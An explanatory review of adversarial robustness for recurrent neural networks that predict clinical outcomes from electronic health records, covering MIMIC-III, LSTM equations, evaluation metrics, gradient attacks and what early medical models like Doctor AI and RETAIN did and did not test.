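# Adversarial attacks on recurrent neural networks for clinical time series, and the case for robustness testing

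## What is a recurrent clinical prediction model, and what is an adversarial example?

A recurrent clinical prediction model is a neural network that reads a patient's record in time order and estimates the chance of an outcome, such as death before discharge or a first diagnosis of heart failure. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model's output wrong. Most early work on adversarial examples for neural networks dealt with photographs. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, brought the idea to medicine by attacking a network that predicts death from intensive-care records. In their review of earlier attacks, they found none on recurrent networks for medical data.

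### Two forms of patient record

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's stored clinical data. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that the share of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States with at least a basic digital system rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 75.5% in 2014. Before a recurrent network can read an EHR, its builders have to turn the record into numbers, usually in one of two forms.

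A clinical time series is a grid, with one row per measurement and one column per hour. Sun and colleagues used six vital signs and thirteen laboratory values over 48 hours, so each patient became a 19 × 48 matrix with 912 entries. Here are four rows and four hours for an invented patient:

| | Hour 45 | Hour 46 | Hour 47 | Hour 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats/min) | 96 | 101 | 108 | 112 |
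| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 118 | 112 | 104 | 97 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 1.9 | 1.9* | 1.9* | 3.4 |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 139 | 139* | 139* | 137 |

The asterisks mark hours in which nobody took a blood sample. Nurses chart heart rate roughly every hour, but laboratory values arrive far less often. The network needs a number in every cell, so software fills the gaps. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) carries the last value forward, or inserts a preset normal value if there is no earlier one. It also gives the network a missingness mask, a second grid of zeros and ones that marks which values were measured. Sun and colleagues filled gaps with the patient's average for that measurement. With either method, an attacker who changes an entry may be changing a filled-in value rather than a measurement.

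A visit sequence looks quite different. It lists a patient's visits in time order, and each visit is an unordered set of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Suppose the whole vocabulary had five codes: hypertension, diabetes, heart failure, metformin (a diabetes drug) and echocardiogram. A patient with three visits might then look like this:

- March, hypertension: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- June, hypertension, diabetes and metformin: (1, 1, 0, 1, 0)
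- November, heart failure and echocardiogram: (0, 0, 1, 0, 1)

Real vocabularies are much larger. *Doctor AI* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2015) used records from 263,706 patients of Sutter Health, a Californian care provider, with 38,594 distinct codes. The average visit had 3.22 codes, so nearly every position in a visit's vector is zero. Visits were 76 days apart on average, and some later networks explicitly account for these gaps. The important difference for an attacker is that a code such as "heart failure" can only be added or removed, whereas a sodium value can be changed slightly, from 139 to 138.

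### MIMIC-III and the prediction tasks

MIMIC-III, the database behind the 2018 attack, holds de-identified records from the critical care units of one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its adult data cover 38,597 patients, 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 intensive-care stays from 2001 to 2012. Johnson and colleagues report that 11.5% of the adult admissions ended in death in hospital. An average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements, plus billing codes, so researchers can build either form of record from it. Access is free after a course in research ethics and a signed data use agreement, which largely explains the database's popularity. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers about 364,627 people and 94,458 intensive-care stays, according to *M3*, a paper on querying such data with language models. MIMIC-IV still comes from the same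 hospital, so results on either database reflect one hospital's patients and charting habits.

Three tasks recur in this literature. The most common on intensive-care data is predicting death in hospital. Harutyunyan and colleagues have a model predict this from 17 variables recorded over the first 48 hours of a stay. Of the 21,139 stays in their data set, 13.23% ended in death. They also define a harder task, called decompensation, in which the model predicts each hour whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. Only 2.06% of those hours are followed by death within that time.

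Models built on visit sequences more often predict the next diagnosis. Doctor AI uses all visits so far to rank the codes a doctor might record at the next one. A model can also predict the onset of a single disease, as *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) does for heart failure.

### How the network reads a record

A recurrent neural network (RNN) goes through the record one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Write $x_t$ for the column of measurements at hour $t$ (or the code vector of visit $t$) and $h_t$ for the hidden state after reading it. In the simplest version,

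$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b).$$

The matrix $W$ weighs the new measurements, $U$ weighs what the network has kept from earlier hours, and $b$ is a constant. The function tanh squeezes every result into the range from −1 to 1. The same $W$, $U$ and $b$ serve at every hour, which is why one network can read records of different lengths. After the last hour $T$ the network computes a score and turns it into a probability,

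$$z = w^\top h_T + c_0, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If $p$ exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5, the model predicts death. Training adjusts the weights so that the predictions match the known outcomes of past patients as closely as possible.

Simple RNNs have trouble keeping information over many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) deals with this by adding a memory cell $c_t$ and three gates, each a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Leaving out the layer indices, these are the equations that Lipton, Elkan and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks*, used on children's intensive-care records:

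$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= c_{t-1} \odot f_t + g_t \odot i_t\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory the network keeps. The candidate $g_t$ is what the network could add to the memory after processing this hour's measurements, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it the network adds. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state, and only this part of the memory is available to the next hour's gates and the final prediction.

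If a memory entry is 0.8, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the candidate −0.4, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.52. The gates depend on $x_t$, so a changed measurement can alter both what the network adds to its memory and how much of the past it discards. Doctor AI uses a simpler relative of the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has two gates and no separate memory cell.

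### Scoring a model when few patients die

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure of performance when the outcome is rare. In the data of Sun and colleagues, 11.1% of patients died, so a model that predicts survival for everybody is right 88.9% of the time. On the hourly decompensation task, the same approach is almost 98% accurate.

The usual replacement is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of deaths that the model correctly flags against the share of survivors that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who lived. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

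But a high AUC can sit alongside a lot of false alarms. That is where precision and recall come in. Recall is the share of actual deaths that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged patients who actually die. The LSTM in the 2018 paper had an AUC of 0.909, a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.41. For 1,000 patients at that death rate, this works out as follows:

- 111 patients die, and the model flags about 90 of them and misses 21.
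- The model flags about 219 patients in all, so about 129 of the alarms concern people who survive.

If the model's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay fixed but the outcome becomes as rare as decompensation, at 2.06%, precision falls to about 0.10, or nine false alarms for every true one, while the AUC can stay the same. This is why Harutyunyan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common the outcome is. For next-diagnosis models, which rank many codes at once, Choi and colleagues use top-*k* recall, the share of the codes the doctor recorded at the next visit that appear among the model's *k* highest-ranked guesses.

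All of these are averages over records as the hospital stored them, so they don't measure how a prediction changes when somebody alters a record.

### What counts as an adversarial example

The formal definition needs a model $f$ that outputs a label, an original record $x$, a way $D$ of measuring the distance between two records, and a budget $\varepsilon$. In the version that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give for a natural input, an altered record $x'$ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and

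$$D(x, x') \le \varepsilon.$$

The difference $\delta = x' - x$ is the perturbation. In some papers, $x'$ is an adversarial example only if the model classified $x$ correctly, while in others any change of label counts, $f(x') \ne f(x)$. Sun and colleagues attacked only records that their model had classified correctly, so the two definitions agree in their case. With two labels, an attack can change the prediction from "survives" to "dies" or from "dies" to "survives", and one direction may be easier than the other.

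The definition assumes that the change is too small to alter the true answer. This is hardly controversial for a photograph of a cat, but it is less clear for a patient. A large enough rise in lactate describes a sicker person, and a model that raises its estimate in response is working correctly.

Robustness then becomes a question about the worst case. Ordinary evaluation averages the model's loss, a number that grows with its error, over patients. Adversarial evaluation first looks for the worst record within the budget around each patient, and only then takes the average:

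$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

Testing with random noise is a weak substitute for this search. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attacker who searches for the fault deliberately may find it quickly.

How large a perturbation "is" depends on the choice of $D$, and the standard choices are the $L_p$ norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define three of them, and *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) adds $L_1$, the sum of absolute changes. Suppose an attacker rescales every measurement to run from 0 to 1, and then changes three of the 912 entries by +0.10, −0.05 and +0.02:

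| Norm | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | number of entries changed | 3 (0.33% of the record) |
| $L_1$ | sum of the absolute changes | 0.17 |
| $L_2$ | straight-line distance | about 0.11 |
| $L_\infty$ | largest single change | 0.10 |

A change can be small by one of these measures and large by another. Changing all 912 entries by 0.01 gives an $L_\infty$ of only 0.01 but an $L_1$ of 9.12, and it alters every value the hospital recorded. Sun and colleagues wanted few changes, so they penalised $L_1$ during the search and then reported the largest change and the share of entries changed. In visit sequences, adding or deleting a code always changes an entry by exactly 1, so $L_\infty$ is the same whether one code is altered or fifty, and the sensible measure is the number of altered codes.

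Rescaling also makes it harder to judge how much a change matters clinically. If heart rates in the data run from 40 to 180, a change of 0.10 is 14 beats per minute. The same change of 0.10 in another row may be trivial or alarming.

We also need to specify what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume little or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. In practice, white-box attacks use the model's parameters or gradients, while black-box attacks use only its outputs. Few real attackers would have a hospital model's weights, but the white-box case is still the one to test for safety, because a model that resists every white-box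 attack within a given budget also resists every black-box attack within it, and the reverse does not hold.

### Gradients through time

A white-box attacker can use backpropagation to find which input entries to change, and in which direction. During training, backpropagation computes how the model's error changes with each weight. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the same procedure to compute how the output changes with each input entry.

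The loop in a recurrent network looks like an obstacle, because the hidden state feeds back into itself. The remedy is to unroll it: write out one copy of the network for each hour, all with the same weights, and the loop becomes an ordinary chain of 48 steps. For the simple RNN above, the chain rule gives the effect of hour $t$ on the final score $z$:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = w^\top \left[\prod_{k=T}^{t+1} \mathrm{diag}(1-h_k^2)\,U\right]\mathrm{diag}(1-h_t^2)\,W.$$

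Read from left to right, the expression starts at the output and steps back one hour at a time, multiplying at each step by $U$ and by the slope of tanh at that hour. At hour $t$, the matrix $W$ converts the result into one number for each measurement. A single backward pass through the whole sequence gives all 912 numbers. A positive number means that raising that measurement at that hour raises the predicted risk, and a large number means that a small change in the measurement has a large effect on the predicted risk.

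In an LSTM, the most direct route from an earlier input to the prediction runs through the memory cell, where each step multiplies the stored value by the forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.9 and each step is one hour, a change made 24 hours before the prediction keeps about 8% of its effect along this route ($0.9^{24} \approx 0.08$). This is only a rough guide because the change can also affect the prediction through the gates, but it suggests why recent hours may be better targets for an attack.

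The quickest way to use these numbers is the fast gradient sign method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It moves every input by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the model's loss, $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. This keeps $L_\infty$ small but changes nearly every value, which is acceptable for an image but awkward for a medical chart.

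Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this unrolling to extend gradient attacks to RNNs. Their main target was an LSTM that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The attack takes a word, computes which way its numerical representation should move to weaken the current label, and replaces it with the word from a 10,000-word dictionary that best matches that direction. It repeats this until the label flips. One altered review reads "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." Changing an average of 9.18 words, in reviews of about 71 words, made the model misclassify all 2,000 training reviews.

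That sentence also shows a weakness of the result, because no human reader would take it for ordinary English. Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work. The 100% figure also comes from reviews the model had trained on, and its accuracy on unseen reviews was only 78.21% even without an attack. A second experiment used data closer to vital signs, artificial series with five numbers at each of ten steps. The attack shifted chosen steps of the output by altering a couple of input values, but the paper gives examples and no success rate. So by 2016 it was clear that recurrence does not protect a model against gradient attacks, but not how small and how plausible a successful change to a medical record could be.

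### Testing is not proof

Robustness testing means searching for inputs that break a model. Formal verification means proving that no such input exists within a stated set. For a record $x$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, the property to prove is

$$\forall x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon:\quad f(x') = f(x).$$

A proof covers all of the infinitely many $x'$ in the region, whereas a test examines one at a time, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. A verifier can prove the property, find a counterexample, or fail to decide, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) writes as 1, −1 and 0.

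Each record has a true distance to its nearest adversarial example. A successful attack shows that this distance is at most the size of the perturbation it found, while a proof shows that it is more than $\varepsilon$. Carlini and Wagner describe these as upper and lower bounds on robustness. A failed attack gives neither bound, because a better attack might have succeeded.

A vulnerable model can look robust if the attacks used to test it are too weak. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden image classifiers, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three stronger attacks, which found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes checking an attack by running it on a near-copy of the defended model that contains a planted adversarial example.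 If the attack misses the planted example, its failure on the original model is weak evidence that the model is robust. Testing is still useful. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls it crucial for critical systems even though it offers no formal guarantee, and a single successful attack on a record proves that the model is vulnerable on that record.

In their 2018 medical paper, Sun and colleagues write that no one had used the existing attacks to "verify the robustness of RNN models on medical sequence data". In formal methods, "verify" means to prove, but here it means to test by attack. Their algorithm searches for a small change to a patient's record that flips the model's prediction, and stops when it finds one. Such a change shows that the model is fragile on that record. If the search fails, the record may be safe, or the search may have been too weak.

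## What did the builders of medical recurrent networks test, and what did they leave out?

The researchers who built the main medical recurrent networks between 2015 and 2018 mostly tested accuracy on patients held out of training. Some also compared predicted risks with actual death rates, retrained a model on another hospital's data, or identified which diagnoses had raised a prediction. One group edited a patient's record by hand to see how the prediction would change. But none of the four papers in the table below contains a search for the smallest change that would flip a prediction.

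### Five models and their results

Lipton and colleagues worked with 10,401 stays in the intensive care unit of Children's Hospital Los Angeles, each lasting between 12 hours and several months. From 13 measurements, such as blood pressure, glucose and urine output, their LSTM had to work out which of 128 diagnoses the doctors had recorded. A network that answers only at the end of a long stay must carry information across a great many steps. They therefore trained it to give the right answer after every hour as well, a technique they call target replication. If $\ell_t$ is the error at hour $t$, the training loss is

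$$\alpha\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_T,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the hourly answers count. In their larger network, target replication raised the AUC over all pairs of patient and diagnosis from 0.838 to 0.856. An ordinary network without recurrence reached 0.855, but it needed 143 hand-designed summaries of the same data, such as each measurement's minimum and slope. So the LSTM roughly drew level with careful feature design, which was a good result for a model working from hourly measurements. Performance varied a lot between diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.997 for diabetic ketoacidosis and about 0.6 for thyroid disorders.

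Doctor AI is a two-layer GRU that Choi and colleagues trained on 85% of their Sutter Health patients and tested on the other 15%. It ranks 1,183 diagnosis categories, and its top 30 predictions included 79.6% of the categories that doctors recorded at the next visit. But chronically ill patients get the same codes repeatedly, and listing each patient's most frequent past codes already gives 71.7%. The network improves on that by about eight percentage points, or a little over a quarter of what the list missed.

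Doctor AI gives no reasons for its guesses. RETAIN, which largely the same group published a year later, was an attempt to fix that. It first turns the codes $x_j$ of each visit into a shorter list of numbers, $v_j = W_{emb}x_j$. Two recurrent networks then run backwards from the latest visit and compute weights. One produces a single number $\alpha_j$ for the importance of visit $j$, and the other produces a list $\beta_j$ that weighs the separate entries of $v_j$. For a single disease, the prediction is

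$$p=\sigma(w^\top c+b),\qquad c=\sum_j \alpha_j\,\beta_j\odot v_j .$$

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not, using records from the 18 months before the diagnosis. Its AUC was 0.8705, against 0.8706 for an ordinary two-layer RNN and 0.790 for logistic regression. Making the structure more readable therefore barely reduced accuracy.

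By this time research groups were using different data and defining the same task differently, so their results were hard to compare. Harutyunyan and colleagues responded with a public benchmark built from MIMIC-III. It has 42,276 intensive-care stays, a fixed test set of 15% of the patients, and four tasks: predicting death in hospital, predicting decompensation, predicting remaining length of stay, and recognizing 25 conditions. They also proposed the channel-wise LSTM, which gives each of the 17 measurements its own small LSTM before another LSTM combines the outputs. Their LSTMs beat linear models on all four tasks, although three of the six had no statistically significant advantage in predicting death in hospital. The best decompensation model had an AUC of 0.91, and the average AUC over the 25 conditions was 0.776.

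*Scalable and Accurate Deep Learning with Electronic Health Records*, a 2018 Google study by Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, went beyond intensive care to general hospital records. According to Harutyunyan and colleagues, it used several network designs, some based on LSTMs, to predict death, unplanned readmission, long stays and diagnoses on private data. Rajkomar and colleagues combined several networks to predict from the first 24 hours who would stay longer than a week, and got AUCs of 0.86 and 0.85 on two data sets. Harutyunyan's group got 0.84 on MIMIC-III with a model they had not trained for that question. Rajkomar and colleagues also reported 95% confidence intervals, which they computed by repeatedly resampling the data (bootstrapping).

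Two other recurrent models of the period, T-LSTM and GRU-D, account for elapsed time or missing values inside the network, which may give an attacker more inputs to change.

### Checks beyond accuracy

In the Doctor AI abstract, Choi and colleagues write that they adapted the model from one institution to another without a substantial loss of accuracy. They took the weights learned from Sutter's primary care patients, continued training on 2,290 patients from MIMIC-II, an earlier version of the intensive-care database, and tested the model on 405 others. It performed more than 10% better than a model trained on MIMIC-II alone. A small hospital can evidently benefit from a large one's data, but the experiment doesn't show how the original model would have performed at the second hospital without retraining. Harutyunyan and colleagues warn that data from a single record system may contain systematic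 biases, and leave tests on other data to future work.

Calibration is separate from ranking. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk of death die. Harutyunyan's group checked calibration by eye and computed no formal measure. They sorted the predictions into ten bins and plotted the average predicted risk in each bin against the actual death rate. The LSTMs looked reasonable for death in hospital and worse for decompensation, where deaths are rarer.

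Both groups gave some thought to missing data when designing their models, but less when testing them. Lipton and colleagues filled gaps from earlier and later values, and inserted a normal value if a variable was never measured during the stay. Filling backwards puts later information into earlier hours, and they acknowledge that this contaminated a few of the hour-by-hour predictions they show. They planned to add indicators of missing values, which Harutyunyan's group did include. Neither group tested how much a prediction changes when a previously available measurement goes missing.

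RETAIN has the most developed method for explaining a prediction. Once the weights are known, the score is a plain sum over codes, and the contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$ is

$$\omega_{j,k}=\alpha_j\,w^\top\big(\beta_j\odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\,x_{j,k}.$$

For one heart failure patient, the codes for earlier skin problems contributed little, while recent codes for an irregular heartbeat and valve disease contributed a lot, which makes medical sense. But the formula holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, and the two recurrent networks compute those weights from the codes. Deleting a code therefore also changes the weights of other codes and visits, so the real effect on the prediction may be larger or smaller than $\omega_{j,k}$. A code with a small contribution could still be a good target for an attacker.

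Choi and colleagues then edited this patient's record by hand to see whether RETAIN takes the order of visits into account and how it responds to added medication codes. When they reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%, so the model does use the order of events. When they instead added two kinds of heart medication from day 219 on, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. They took this as a sign that proper medication can help to reduce the patient's risk, but the experiment can't show that, because they changed only the record. It does show that a few added drug codes can move the estimate by three percentage points. These edits are the closest that any of these builders came to an attack, but Choi and colleagues did not look for the changes that would move the prediction most. Other researchers later did that with RETAIN.

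For the Doctor AI paper, Choi and colleagues also invented two patients, each with 200 visits and the same single diagnosis every time. One had hypertension and the other had Klinefelter's syndrome, a rare chromosomal condition. The model quickly settled on fairly specific predictions for the hypertension patient. Its predictions for the Klinefelter's patient were more scattered and consisted mostly of common codes, though the top 30 also included Parkinson's disease and cancer of the tongue. The test gives some indication of how the network behaves on records unlike its training data, but it yields no error rate because nobody knows the right answer for such patients. Later researchers used synthetic patients more systematically, to test whether models react to dangerous values.

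Harutyunyan and colleagues looked at failures on real patients. They plotted the decompensation model's hourly predictions for 100 patients who died and 100 chosen at random. For many of those who died, the predicted risk was high days in advance. For many others it rose only in the last few hours, and for a few it was not high even in the last hour. They comment that a model with an AUC of 0.91 can still make "trivial mistakes".

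For the first four models, the checks compare as follows:

| Model | Second hospital | Calibration | Missing data | Explanation of predictions | Records invented or altered by hand | Worst-case perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM of Lipton and colleagues | None | None | Gaps filled, effect not tested | Hourly predictions for selected patients | None | None |
| Doctor AI | Retrained on MIMIC-II | None | None | Expert review of sample cases | Two invented patients | None |
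| RETAIN | None | Only indirectly, through the log-likelihood | None | Contribution of each code, shown for one patient | One record reversed, then given added drugs | None |
| LSTMs of Harutyunyan and colleagues | Left to future work | Plots, no formal measure | Mask supplied as an input | Hourly risk for 200 patients | None | None |

The last column is understandably empty. These researchers were trying to find out whether recurrent networks could predict anything useful from medical records, and there is little reason to attack a model that can't. But nothing in the other columns substitutes for an adversarial test.

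The test data were also cleaner than a hospital's live data would be. Harutyunyan's group removed extreme outliers and excluded every admission with a transfer between units or more than one intensive-care stay. This is sensible for a benchmark, but a typing error or a faulty sensor in a working hospital may produce the kind of extreme value that the group removed.

### Two models with the same AUC

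Held-out accuracy doesn't measure adversarial vulnerability, because a model can predict correctly on the held-out records and still predict wrongly when those records are slightly altered.

Suppose the laboratory measures every patient's lactate at hour 46, and the software copies the value into hour 47 because nobody takes another sample. Rescale lactate to run from 0 to 1, and call the two entries $a$ and $b$. Two models predict death whenever their score is above zero:

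$$z_A = a-0.5,\qquad z_B = 10a-9b-0.5.$$

In every stored record $a=b$, so $10a-9b=a$ and both models give every patient the same score. They therefore have the same AUC and make the same errors.

Now take a patient with $a=b=0.6$. Both scores are 0.1, which corresponds to a predicted risk of about 52%. To flip model A's prediction, an attacker has to lower $a$ by more than 0.1. For model B, lowering $a$ by 0.011 is enough. An attacker who can change both entries needs even less: lower $a$ and raise $b$ by 0.0053 each, and the prediction flips. For a linear score with weights $w$, the distance to the decision boundary, measured by the largest single change, is

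$$\frac{|z|}{\|w\|_1},$$

which is 0.1/1 = 0.1 for model A and 0.1/19 ≈ 0.0053 for model B. Two models that no held-out test can tell apart differ by a factor of 19 in how easily an attacker can fool them.

Most of the other checks in the table would miss this too:

- The two calibration plots are identical, because the predicted risks are identical.
- Bootstrapping only resamples the same stored records, so the confidence intervals don't help.
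- A second hospital's data would show no difference if its software filled gaps in the same way.
- Contribution scores would give a hint. For this patient, model B has contributions of +6.0 and −5.4 that nearly cancel, which ought to make somebody suspicious.

A gradient attack would find the weakness at once, since the gradient of model B's score is simply (10, −9).

Training on prediction error alone would not favour model A over model B, because the two have the same error on every record. Many builders add a penalty on large weights, which would favour A, whose squared weights sum to 1 rather than 181. But Choi and colleagues applied this penalty only to the output weights of Doctor AI, and in RETAIN they exempted the two recurrent networks. The penalty is meant to prevent overfitting, and none of these groups measured whether it also improved robustness.

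Real records are messier than this example, but laboratory values do repeat from hour to hour where software has filled the gaps. An attacker can exploit the difference between models A and B only by editing the grid after the software has filled it. If the attacker changes the lactate result before the software copies it, $a$ and $b$ change together, and model B is exactly as hard to fool as model A.

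Sun and colleagues point out that the distance to the decision boundary also varies between patients. If the model is unsure about a patient, the record lies close to the boundary, and a smaller change will flip the prediction. Uncertainty is a reasonable guide to this distance within one model but not across models, as the patient with a 52% risk shows, so nobody can judge a model's robustness from its predicted probabilities.

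### The gap that Sun and colleagues described

Sun and colleagues end their review of earlier work by claiming that nobody had used the attacks they list to test recurrent networks on medical sequences or to learn which parts of a medical record matter. The second gap was at least as important to them as the first. They wanted to use attacks as a screening tool to show clinicians which measurements could do the most damage if recorded wrongly.

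Their list supports the first claim. Most of the attacks it includes are on image classifiers. The attacks on recurrent and other sequence models either add, remove or change words in a text, or disguise malicious software to get it past a detector. None of them involves patients. The 2016 attack by Papernot and colleagues, on film reviews and artificial number series, also fits the claim, as do the four papers in the table, whose builders ran no attacks.

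But the claim covers only the attacks in that review, and a short survey in a conference-style paper would be weak evidence that nobody had attacked a medical recurrent network before. The safer reading is that by 2018 research on medical recurrent networks and research on adversarial attacks had developed largely separately, and that Sun and colleagues brought them together.

Sun and colleagues argue that complex networks can have fragile decision boundaries, and that medical data may make this worse because they are sparse, noisy and high-dimensional. The lactate example shows one way this could happen. The more entries a record has that never vary independently in the training data, the more ways a network's output can go wrong when someone varies them. In 2018 this was still a hypothesis about medical models. To test it, Sun and colleagues used an LSTM based on a simplified version of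 Lipton and colleagues' design. Their results are therefore relevant to this family of models, but not directly to the Los Angeles model.

### A later audit of Doctor AI

Researchers later examined these models for faults, but not necessarily for this one. In *FairLens*, Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues (2020) audited Doctor AI as if it were a commercial product whose code the hospital could not inspect. They trained it on MIMIC-IV data from 29,276 patients, validated it on another 4,759, and used the records of 9,662 others to represent the hospital's own archive.

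When Panigutti and colleagues retrained Doctor AI, its top 30 guesses contained 71.2% of the recorded codes, compared with the original 79.6%. They used much less data, with an average of 3.76 admissions per patient instead of about 55 visits, and had the model predict a different set of diagnosis categories. The drop therefore does not measure how much accuracy an already trained model loses when it moves to a new hospital.

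The audit mainly examined fairness. It divided the patients into 432 overlapping groups by age, sex, ethnicity and insurance. For each group, it measured the distance between the distribution of codes the model predicted and the distribution doctors had recorded. The largest gap was for Black men aged 15 to 25 with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. For them, the model predicted mood disorders far too often and schizophrenia too rarely. Chance may account for part of the gap, because this group had only 16 patients and scores varied most among small groups. An explanation tool then identified the items in the patients' histories that drove the errors, such as an earlier code for suicidal thoughts.

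This check is valuable because overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. But it still averages over groups of real patients. A hospital can use it to find which patients the model serves badly, though not to measure how small a change to one patient's record would alter the prediction. Panigutti and colleagues mention counterfactual examples, which are changed records that lead to a different prediction, as future work. Finding the nearest one is almost the same search that an attacker would run.

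## Do elapsed time and missing values give an attacker further inputs to change?

Elapsed time and missing values give an attacker further inputs to change if the model uses them. A time-aware LSTM (T-LSTM) takes the time since the previous record as an input, and GRU-D takes a missingness mask, so an attacker can change the dates or the mask as well as the measurements. In experiments reported in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used the pattern of missing values to control mortality predictions. A brief search found no published attack that changes the dates given to a time-aware clinical model, so the models' equations are the main guide to what such an attack could do.

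### Why clinical records are irregular

People go to hospital when they are ill, so the time between visits varies. Sun, Hong and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind the 2018 attack, give the example of a patient admitted in March 2006, July 2006 and February 2011 in *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Irregularly Sampled Medical Time Series*. Within a stay, laboratory tests are infrequent, and staff take more measurements when a symptom gets worse. Most cells are therefore empty when the records are placed on a regular time grid. According to the review, about 81% are empty in the intensive-care records of a 2012 prediction contest, and 85% in MIMIC-III.

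These gaps carry information about the patient. In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2018) found that how often a measurement was missing in MIMIC-III correlated with patients' deaths and diagnoses, usually most strongly for measurements that staff normally record. This is plausible because doctors who order an extra test often suspect a problem.

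A model can use elapsed time and missing values in two ways. Its builders can put the data on a regular time grid, fill the empty cells and supply a missingness mask. Or they can skip the grid and give the network the time between consecutive records.

### How T-LSTM discounts old memory

An ordinary LSTM updates its memory in the same way whether the last visit was yesterday or two years ago. Baytas, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Patient Subtyping via Time-Aware LSTM Networks*, wanted recent details to fade over a long gap without losing the patient's overall profile. Their T-LSTM splits the memory $C_{t-1}$ into a short-term part $C^S$ and a long-term part $C^T$, and discounts only the short-term part:

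$$
\begin{aligned}
C^S_{t-1} &= \tanh(W_d\,C_{t-1}+b_d)\\
C^T_{t-1} &= C_{t-1}-C^S_{t-1}\\
C^*_{t-1} &= C^T_{t-1}+g(\Delta_t)\,C^S_{t-1}\\
C_t &= f_t\odot C^*_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde C_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the time since the previous record, $g$ is a function that decreases as that time grows, and $\tilde C_t$ is the candidate memory. The gates and the step from memory to hidden state are the same as in an ordinary LSTM. The names "short-term" and "long-term" are the designers' interpretation. Training sets $W_d$ and $b_d$ to reduce the model's error, which doesn't guarantee that a chest infection is stored in the short-term part and diabetes in the long-term part.

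For data with long gaps, Baytas and colleagues take $g$ from DeepCare, an earlier medical network:

$$g(\Delta)=\frac{1}{\log(e+\Delta)},$$

with the natural logarithm. It equals 1 when there is no gap and falls slowly towards 0. For data with short gaps they suggest $1/\Delta$ instead.

Baytas and colleagues built T-LSTM for patient subtyping, or sorting patients into groups whose disease develops in similar ways. They used an auto-encoder, in which one network compresses a record into a short list of numbers and another rebuilds the record from that list, and then clustered the lists.

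The synthetic data came from four known groups, with random elements deleted from each sequence to make the time gaps uneven. The Rand index measures the share of sequence pairs that a clustering correctly puts together or keeps apart. On this index, T-LSTM averaged 0.96, an ordinary LSTM 0.90, and a variant that discounts the forget gate, as DeepCare does, 0.85.

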